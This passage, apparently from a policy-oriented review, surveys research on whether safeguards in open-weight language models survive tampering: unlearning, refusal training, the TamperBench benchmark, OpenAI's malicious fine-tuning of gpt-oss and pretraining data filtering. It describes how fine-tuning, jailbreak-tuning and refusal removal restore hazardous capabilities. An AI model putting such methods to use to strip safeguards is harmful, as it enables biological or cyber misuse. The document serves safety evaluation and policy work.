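| Random Misdirection (RMU) | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Most of these methods work very well when tested only with prompts. Circuit breaking lowered the model's score from 70% to 26%, almost the level of guessing, and barely harmed its conversational ability. The best prompt attack raised the score by only two points, but tampering brought it back to 66%. Attackers recovered more than 30 points against every method that left the model working well, and no fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples.

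These results come from one small model, and each method used at most 1,600 hazardous passages. Casper and colleagues suggest that longer unlearning, or unlearning during pretraining, might be more durable. They also say that training after pretraining may be unable to properly remove some kinds of knowledge, however long it runs.

Their review of the wider field found a large gap between claims and outside tests. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. When other researchers test the defences, the best hold for several hundred steps, and the leading safety-training and unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps. The difference in units could explain some of this gap, since several hundred steps can easily contain thousands of examples. Hossain and colleagues restate the defenders'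 claims in steps, which makes the gap look clearer than it is. But units can't explain the gap for TAR, because the outside testers used the original attacks and code.

### Refusals under TamperBench

Researchers have long known that refusals are fragile. In 2023, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Since then, researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals last, but they tested them in different ways, so it was hard to tell whether any of them worked.

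Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, first released in February 2026, to test models and defences in the same way. They used 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They altered each model in nine ways: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one method that changed the model's internal activity while it ran. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the one that made the model most harmful while staying within the limit on lost ability. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each reply from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

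Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with tricks from jailbreak prompts, but plain fine-tuning was nearly as effective. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that brought the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

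The added defences made little difference. A defence that extends circuit breaking had a worst score of 0.87, against 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only about 18% on the general test even before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from not following the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

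Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Four left the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models where the researchers made the comparison. Two others cut the Llama models' general ability scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacks still produced harmfulness scores of 0.70 or more. The seventh, TAR, helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

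These defences ran with the settings from their original papers, so they may have underperformed. Hossain and colleagues checked this by tuning two of them against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. This helped a good deal in some cases. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. A defence like Booster could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages, a few of which happen to be harmful, but it would not stop someone who wanted to remove the refusals.

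TamperBench measures a model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters poses little threat even if it answers all of them. The results show that a developer could not rely on refusals to keep a more knowledgeable model under a ceiling on hazardous knowledge after tampering, but not that any of the 21 models would exceed such a ceiling.

### Why the abilities come back

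The speed of recovery is evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 examples raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is roughly 300 more correct answers. The 64 short passages can hardly contain all of them, so many must already have been in the model.

After the strongest attacks, models scored between 57% and 71% under every method except TAR. Retraining might have restored their test-taking technique rather than their knowledge, but always picking the longest answer scores only 46%.

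Fine-tuning on harmless data is a cleaner test. Qi and colleagues reason that if a model has really lost some information, training it on text without that information should not bring it back. When they fine-tuned TAR's model on text that TAR was designed to leave alone, its WMDP-Bio score largely recovered. They also tested Representation Noising. The Representation Noising paper had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues undid most of the protection by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

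O'Brien and colleagues saw the same with circuit breaking. When they fine-tuned their protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, the protection quickly stopped working, while models trained without the hazardous documents gained no hazardous knowledge.

These results fit the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described. Circuit breaking, like refusal training, can leave the weights that encode virology largely intact, so further training only has to disturb the newer changes. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR, too, works largely by destabilising the early part of an attacker's training, which would explain why its success varied so much between runs.

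An attacker therefore may not need any hazardous data, and a company may accidentally weaken a safeguard when it adapts a model for its own use. Harmless fine-tuning usually does less damage than a deliberate attack. In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. Still, a test that measures only how much training on hazardous text a safeguard can withstand would miss the damage from harmless fine-tuning.

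### A stronger defence from 2026

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which trains a model to keep refusing under longer simulated attacks than were practical with earlier methods. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for several hundred steps and records how much each weight changes. The developer then trains the real model to respond safely both as it is and with those changes added to its weights. Simulating a new attack for every training step would take too much compute, so PATCHER reuses each one for up to 1,000 steps. Even so, the basic version takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

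The main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 2,000-step attack. Afterward, the PATCHER model gave fully harmful replies to 18% of requests in one benchmark, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91% for one with TAR. This is a real improvement, and the attack ran well beyond the several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues found in outside tests.

The protection was weaker when the attack used harmful examples from a source the defence had not trained on. The PATCHER model gave harmful replies to 37% of the requests with one such source and to 71% with another, compared with 76% for ordinary safety training. Protection also declined as the number of examples grew. These are serious weaknesses because attackers choose their own data and can usually find more.

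The main attack was also milder than its length suggests, because only a fifth of its examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. That mixture resembles an attempt to slip harmful data past a company's fine-tuning service. Someone with downloaded weights doesn't need to disguise harmful data, which is why Hossain and colleagues used nothing else in their jailbreak-tuning attacks. According to its paper, PATCHER also withstands other proportions of harmful data, but its developers ran these tests themselves, as TAR's developers did for its first results. The tests also measure only whether the model refuses, so a regulator would need a separate test of how much hazardous biology it knows.

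## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what other people might do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this experiment malicious fine-tuning. They object that developers of earlier open-weight models had measured how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker would retrain the model first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

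### The assumed attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines a capability level called "High". In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI tested whether a well-equipped attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to High in biology or cybersecurity. It left out the framework's third area, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from High there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

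Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a large compute budget (for example, seven figures in US dollars), but who cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Academic tests usually assume a far smaller tampering budget.

It is also close to the cost of the original training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $4.2 million. An attacker near the top of the range could pay for a whole training run, but would mainly lack the expertise and data to make it work.

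The same figure implies roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at about 40% of their top speed. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the AI Act would not presume that gpt-oss-120b poses systemic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty in Europe to run this test.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, on the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then made one version as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another as capable as possible in hacking. It has not released either version.

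OpenAI ran the same biology tests on three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and on a version of its closed model o3 trained not to refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so an altered gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too.

### What the altered model could do

OpenAI used four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people outside a field rarely have. Another asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA describes 108 laboratory procedures that each contain a mistake and asks how to fix them. TroubleshootingBench does the same with 52 procedures that scientists wrote from their own work, so a model cannot have read them online. None of the four is WMDP-Bio, and the results can't be compared directly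 with those of Che and colleagues.

The model scores below are percentages from PaperNotes' machine-written summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which gives the paper's charted results as numbers. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after alteration | Best other open-weight model | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
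| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

These numbers fit the paper's account except on tacit knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues report the altered model one point ahead of o3. On that test, o3 ranks first in both the table and OpenAI's model card. Either way, the two score almost the same on it, and o3 is well ahead on both troubleshooting tests.

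The second row shows that testing only the unaltered model can mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the most openly hazardous questions because it refused to answer them. With only the refusals removed, it scored 62.5%. The browser raised the score to 66.9%, and extra biology training raised it to 71.5%. Under a ceiling that applied only to the model as released, gpt-oss would have looked like the safest model on this test.

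The gains were much smaller on the other three tests, which consist of harmless questions that the released model seldom refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. An attacker with far less than a million dollars could therefore probably have achieved most of the gain in OpenAI's worst case.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested the altered model separately. It found the model generally better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable and less thorough than o3. According to PaperNotes, gpt-oss scored 42.2% on SecureBio's virology test with only its refusals removed and 36.4% after the browsing and biology training. The drop is about six of the test's 101 questions and may be due to chance. Even so, the most heavily trained version may not be the most dangerous on every test.

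The hacking results were less dramatic. OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. It mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early, which training on hacking exercises did little to fix.

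More attempts might have helped an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 attempts at each. They think that many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### An absolute threshold and a relative one

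OpenAI based its decision on two comparisons. The first was against the High threshold, and its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The second measured marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with what was already available. OpenAI judged that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models, because on most tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

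Both answers depend heavily on the baseline. On the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI reports a score of 80% for the most common answers among a group of experts and 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile. The altered model scores between the two, and even the released model scores above 63%. On the long-answer test, the altered model scores more than 50 points above the experts.

The case for rating the model below High therefore depends on laboratory troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA it scored 28.2%, against 42% for the median expert and 54% for the stricter expert baseline. On TroubleshootingBench it scored 10.7 points below the experts, a gap of between five and six questions out of 52, while o3 was only about two questions short. If OpenAI had set a threshold of 30% on that test, o3 would have crossed it but the altered gpt-oss would not. Both would have crossed a threshold of 25%.

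In the second comparison, OpenAI at first measured the altered gpt-oss mainly against DeepSeek R1-0528. Gpt-oss scored 7.0 points higher on tacit knowledge, 4.4 higher on ProtocolQA and 7.3 higher on TroubleshootingBench, but 2.9 lower on the long answers. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still working on the comparison, so it added them. Kimi K2 cut gpt-oss's lead on tacit knowledge to 1.1 points. Neither new model beat DeepSeek on ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, so gpt-oss's leads on those tests stayed the same.

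OpenAI cites the new models as confirmation that gpt-oss did not advance the field significantly. That is a fair reading of the four tests together, but the altered gpt-oss would have failed under a stricter rule. If a regulator had barred any release that scored more than five points above the best existing open-weight model on any test of hazardous capabilities, it would have failed on TroubleshootingBench, where Wallace and colleagues call its lead statistically significant.

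The comparison also probably exaggerates the lead, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and the three rivals had no browser. When gpt-oss was also unaltered and had no browser, it led the best rival by 2.7 points on ProtocolQA and 4.6 on TroubleshootingBench, which would have passed the five-point rule.

A year later, the two comparisons could easily have given opposite results. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in that family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity. If open-weight models are as close behind in biology as they are on general ability, some may already have reached High. A new model could then exceed the absolute threshold without being much more capable than the open-weight models already available. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could push open-weight models up to High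 or beyond without any single release making a clear jump, and they recommended considering absolute risk as well.

### METR's review of the method

Before the final experiments, OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to criticise its method. These three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR published its own account in October 2025. OpenAI had shown METR an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on an altered o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The draft's preliminary results were also for o4-mini, so METR advised on the method before OpenAI had applied it to gpt-oss in its final form. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

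The review was not fully independent. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but that OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of the paper.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline, so an error in it could have changed the conclusion. An earlier version of the test had in fact overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. OpenAI also trained the altered model on more examples of faulty laboratory procedures and added TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill. In response to other recommendations, it spelled out its assumptions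 about the attacker and separated refusals from genuine failures in the results.

OpenAI did not resolve METR's main doubt, which concerns the threshold for classifying a model as High. METR had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI lists this among the recommendations it implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology, fixed in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them. This omission is serious for anyone who hopes to use the study as a template for regulation, because outsiders can't check the altered model's published scores against the thresholds.

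METR also notes a case that the assumptions about the attacker don't cover. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result. Other people could then start from a much stronger model.

### The filtered training data

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text. It reused the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. It also cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half.

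Wallace and colleagues checked whether filtering out biology text had weakened gpt-oss by comparing it with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained on the full amount. They trained both models not to refuse and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. They conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains in safety, and add that, for the same reason, an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

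The second conclusion is weaker than the first, because OpenAI did not give the removed documents back to the model. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that restoring the documents might raise the scores further. The comparison is also mainly evidence about the effect of halving the biology text, the only difference in data that they mention. If o4-mini's training data also went through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison cannot be used to judge what those filters achieved. Halving the biology text still leaves a great deal of it, so this was a much milder treatment than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who set out to remove the subject.

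### What developers have published since

At least one other developer has since reported running a tampering test on an open-weight model before releasing it. Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, released its open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. It released those weights on 30 July, according to its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

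Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study designed to elicit the models' worst-case capabilities. One of those organisations, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NVIDIA adds in its documentation for Inkling that the tests included versions with suppressed refusals, to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

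This is close to OpenAI's second comparison. Thinking Machines says it concentrated on added risk because its models are not the most capable available. It calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Customisation matters because it is the company's current focus, according to Axios, and users can fine-tune Inkling on the company's own service. The models available for download had also improved in the year since gpt-oss, so a model in July 2026 could be considerably more capable than gpt-oss and still add little to what people could already download.

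Thinking Machines wants to know whether curating pretraining data, or intervening after pretraining, can reduce dangerous abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, and calls this an open research question.

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying harmful content, which it made by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models. OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case study, reasoning that the earlier result still applied because the new training added no biology or cybersecurity data. This seems reasonable, since an attacker could already start from gpt-oss itself.

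Outside evaluators sometimes test closed models more thoroughly than open-weight ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of its flagship closed model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version with only the external classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. Before the public release on 17 November, SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

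Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so outsiders had to test the model themselves. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Refusals therefore did not lower GLM-5.2's scores, but further training in biology or hacking could still raise them.

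## How well filtered language models resist fine-tuning

Filtering pretraining data has withstood more adversarial fine-tuning than any safeguard that developers add after pretraining. In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous biology out of their models' training text, then ran a larger fine-tuning attack than any in the ten earlier studies they used for comparison.

### A keyword list and a classifier

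O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from about 24,000 papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected on the benchmark's hazardous topics. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from roughly 15,000 of the papers and kept 6,178 terms that occurred disproportionately in those papers. A program then searched every training document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training data, including nearly 92% of pretraining documents.

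A classifier can then check the rest. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a text is to contain hazardous biology. The word search takes almost no compute, and the classifier has to read only about one document in twelve. Building the filter and applying both stages to all the training text took 0.83% as much compute as training the main model.

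O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discards every document the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The keywords are broad and include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Another version removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.5 out of 1, or 0.94% of pretraining documents. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter discards are probably harmless. The researchers deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous ones.

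### Scores before tampering

The filtered models trained on a little text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio and the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Answers rated separately (1,076 questions) | General ability |
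|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only (the strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored about 25%, about the same as guessing, when they rated each answer separately. They scored about ten points above guessing when shown all four options, perhaps because the options gave them clues. Before any tampering, circuit breaking applied to the unfiltered model worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better when the model was shown all four options and slightly worse when it rated each answer separately.

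Filtering barely changed general ability. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of knowledge, by 1.7 points. The highest average in the table is due almost entirely to one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

The exact level at which a regulator sets a ceiling could also matter a lot. The strong-filter model scored 35.4% on the 868 questions in one set of the paper's results and 34.7% in another, a difference of six questions. If the limit were 35%, the developer could publish the model based on the second result but not the first.

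O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models scored low just because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned one on about 99,000 harmless practice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Its score rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The unfiltered model improved by about the same amount, so lack of practice does not explain the gap. But the filtered model would have crossed a 35% ceiling without learning any hazardous biology, so a regulator would need to allow a margin for test practice.

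### 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on two passes through the full collection of hazardous papers, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This data was about as relevant as an attacker could get, because it includes papers that the benchmark's makers had used to write the questions. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA.

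The researchers report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, whether or not those models also had a defence called latent adversarial training. Another safeguard did better than filtering against only one form of tampering, in which the researchers attacked the models' activations directly without changing the weights. This attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores when they rated each answer separately, so the researchers suspect that it mostly improved their test-taking.

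Resistance here means that the models regained the knowledge slowly. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores as curves and describe the models as resisting "up to" 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, summarise the same experiment as showing that an attacker needs up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. On that reading, the filter delayed recovery, but an attacker with the right papers could still achieve it for less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run more.

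The researchers also tried to teach the models falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and adding them to the last phase of training. This slightly slowed the models' recovery on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised their scores on other tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

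### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

The usual explanation is that unlearning only suppresses knowledge, which an attacker can uncover, while filtering leaves the knowledge absent, so the attacker has to teach it from scratch. If this is right, unlearned models should recover abruptly, even when fine-tuned on unrelated text, while filtered models should recover gradually and only when fine-tuned on text about the missing subject.

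The experiments mostly support this. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and fine-tuned their models on medical papers. A model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, one of the methods that Che and colleagues tested, started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved more gradually.

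*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in tiny models trained on children's stories. The paper expressed each model's skill on a forbidden topic as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same level. Fine-tuning on 128 passages per topic raised this share from 84% to 98% after unlearning, but only from 78% to 87% after filtering.

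*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also presents filtering as a response to the fragility of safety training. However, most of the evidence comes from how models behave when retrained. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few researchers have looked inside models for the difference between deep and shallow ignorance.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. Among models with 1.8 billion parameters, the one filtered document by document needed only 1.5 times as many as the one treated with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents, but reported a more than tenfold advantage over circuit breaking.

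Several differences between the studies could explain this. Rathi and Radford set their filter to balance missed documents against wrongly removed ones, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much. The teams also compared filtering against different safeguards and measured recovery differently. Rathi and Radford retrained a filtered model until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one, which is a harder target than answering a set of questions. A rule-maker shouldn't assume that every document filter will make a model ten times harder to retrain.

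Rathi and Radford got a much larger advantage by filtering individual tokens. Their most thorough version replaces each medical word with a placeholder during training and keeps the rest of the document. The resulting model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the one treated with RMU. A milder version keeps the medical words in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and that model needed three times as many.

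*DETER* (2026) describes a way to add to this protection by training a model against medical text during pretraining. In a model with 113 million parameters, this made medical knowledge harder to restore even without filtering, and it worked considerably better when combined with document filtering. The largest models in the study had about a billion parameters, and the paper does not claim that the results extend to larger models or to real hazards.

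### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked much less well against propensities such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, built by Maini and colleagues, one trained on ordinary text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests and answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. When the researchers instead put examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the filtered model was considerably easier to manipulate. Circuit breaking, which had quickly failed to protect biological knowledge, was effective here.

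Maini's team had suggested that models need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that this applies to propensities but not to knowledge. They reason that a model needs no special facts to be insulting or to agree to a request, and can learn to do both from text that no filter would catch. Facts about how a particular virus spreads are precise and appear in only a small share of documents, so a model has no way to learn them if a developer removes those documents. O'Brien's team tested propensities on only two small models.

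Rathi and Radford trained a model on data with medical words removed. After refusal training, it refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not start refusing ordinary requests. They think the model can recognise medical questions without medical knowledge because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, because toxic sentences mostly use words that also appear elsewhere in the training data.

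The result depended on the kind of filter. The model filtered document by document refused ordinary requests almost as often as it refused health questions, so a developer who wants both safeguards would have to check that the filter hasn't made the model refuse ordinary requests too.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a niche scientific topic. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. Hacking is one example, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as people who attack them. There is better experimental evidence that filtering can limit biological knowledge than that it can limit hacking ability.

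### What happens as models grow

Filtering reduces a large model's knowledge of a subject more than a small model's, at least when each is compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. At the largest size, they estimated about 30 times less compute for document filtering and more than 7,000 times less for removing individual words. Both figures grew with model size.

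Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. For this experiment, they trained the filtered models on data that included virology papers but left out texts on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They suspect that small models learn mostly general patterns of language from texts on a subject such as nuclear physics, and a filtered model can learn those patterns from other text. On this explanation, larger models learn more about the subject itself, so they lose more when those texts are missing. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, so the evidence is weakest for the largest models, which matter most.

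These comparisons measure filtered models against unfiltered models of the same size, but a capability ceiling is usually a fixed score. Filtered models still improve at the missing subject as they grow, though more slowly than unfiltered ones. A much larger model trained with the same filter could therefore exceed a ceiling that the smaller model stayed under, even if the gap between it and its unfiltered counterpart were wider.

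It is also unclear whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to regain medical knowledge through fine-tuning. That share fell faster with size for models treated with RMU, an unlearning method, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew.

Roland and colleagues found that larger filtered models regained less of the missing ability when fine-tuned, but they used the same small sample, about 500,000 tokens per subject, for every model size. That sample equalled about 1.3% of the text on each missing subject that an unfiltered model with 800 million parameters had seen, and about 0.2% for one with 5 billion. They acknowledge that this shrinking share helps explain the trend, and they expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability. Their result applies to an attacker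 who has found a few hundred good passages and cannot get more.

Maiwald and colleagues studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text and found that the share of pretraining needed to restore the lost ability rose with model size, the opposite of Rathi and Radford's result. Part of the disagreement may arise because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If larger models need more training to recover, that training must be a growing share of a fixed amount of pretraining, but it can be a shrinking share of an amount that increases rapidly with size.

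### Mixed results from large developers

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Anthropic's own pretraining data, then trained models from scratch with and without that text. Filtering modestly lowered the score on WMDP questions, which test hazardous knowledge, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless ability.

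Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part of the score above guessing. Measured the same way, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced the score by about 42% on their cleaned-up multiple-choice test. But Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

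Models trained on data from one of Anthropic's filters scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained without any filter. The filter used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of prohibited content, which had been the most accurate of the six classifiers in a test on artificial documents. Claude was too expensive to run on all the pretraining text, so the researchers used it as a second step after a cheaper classifier. A regulator who required developers to use the classifier with the best test score would therefore have chosen this one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter failed because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

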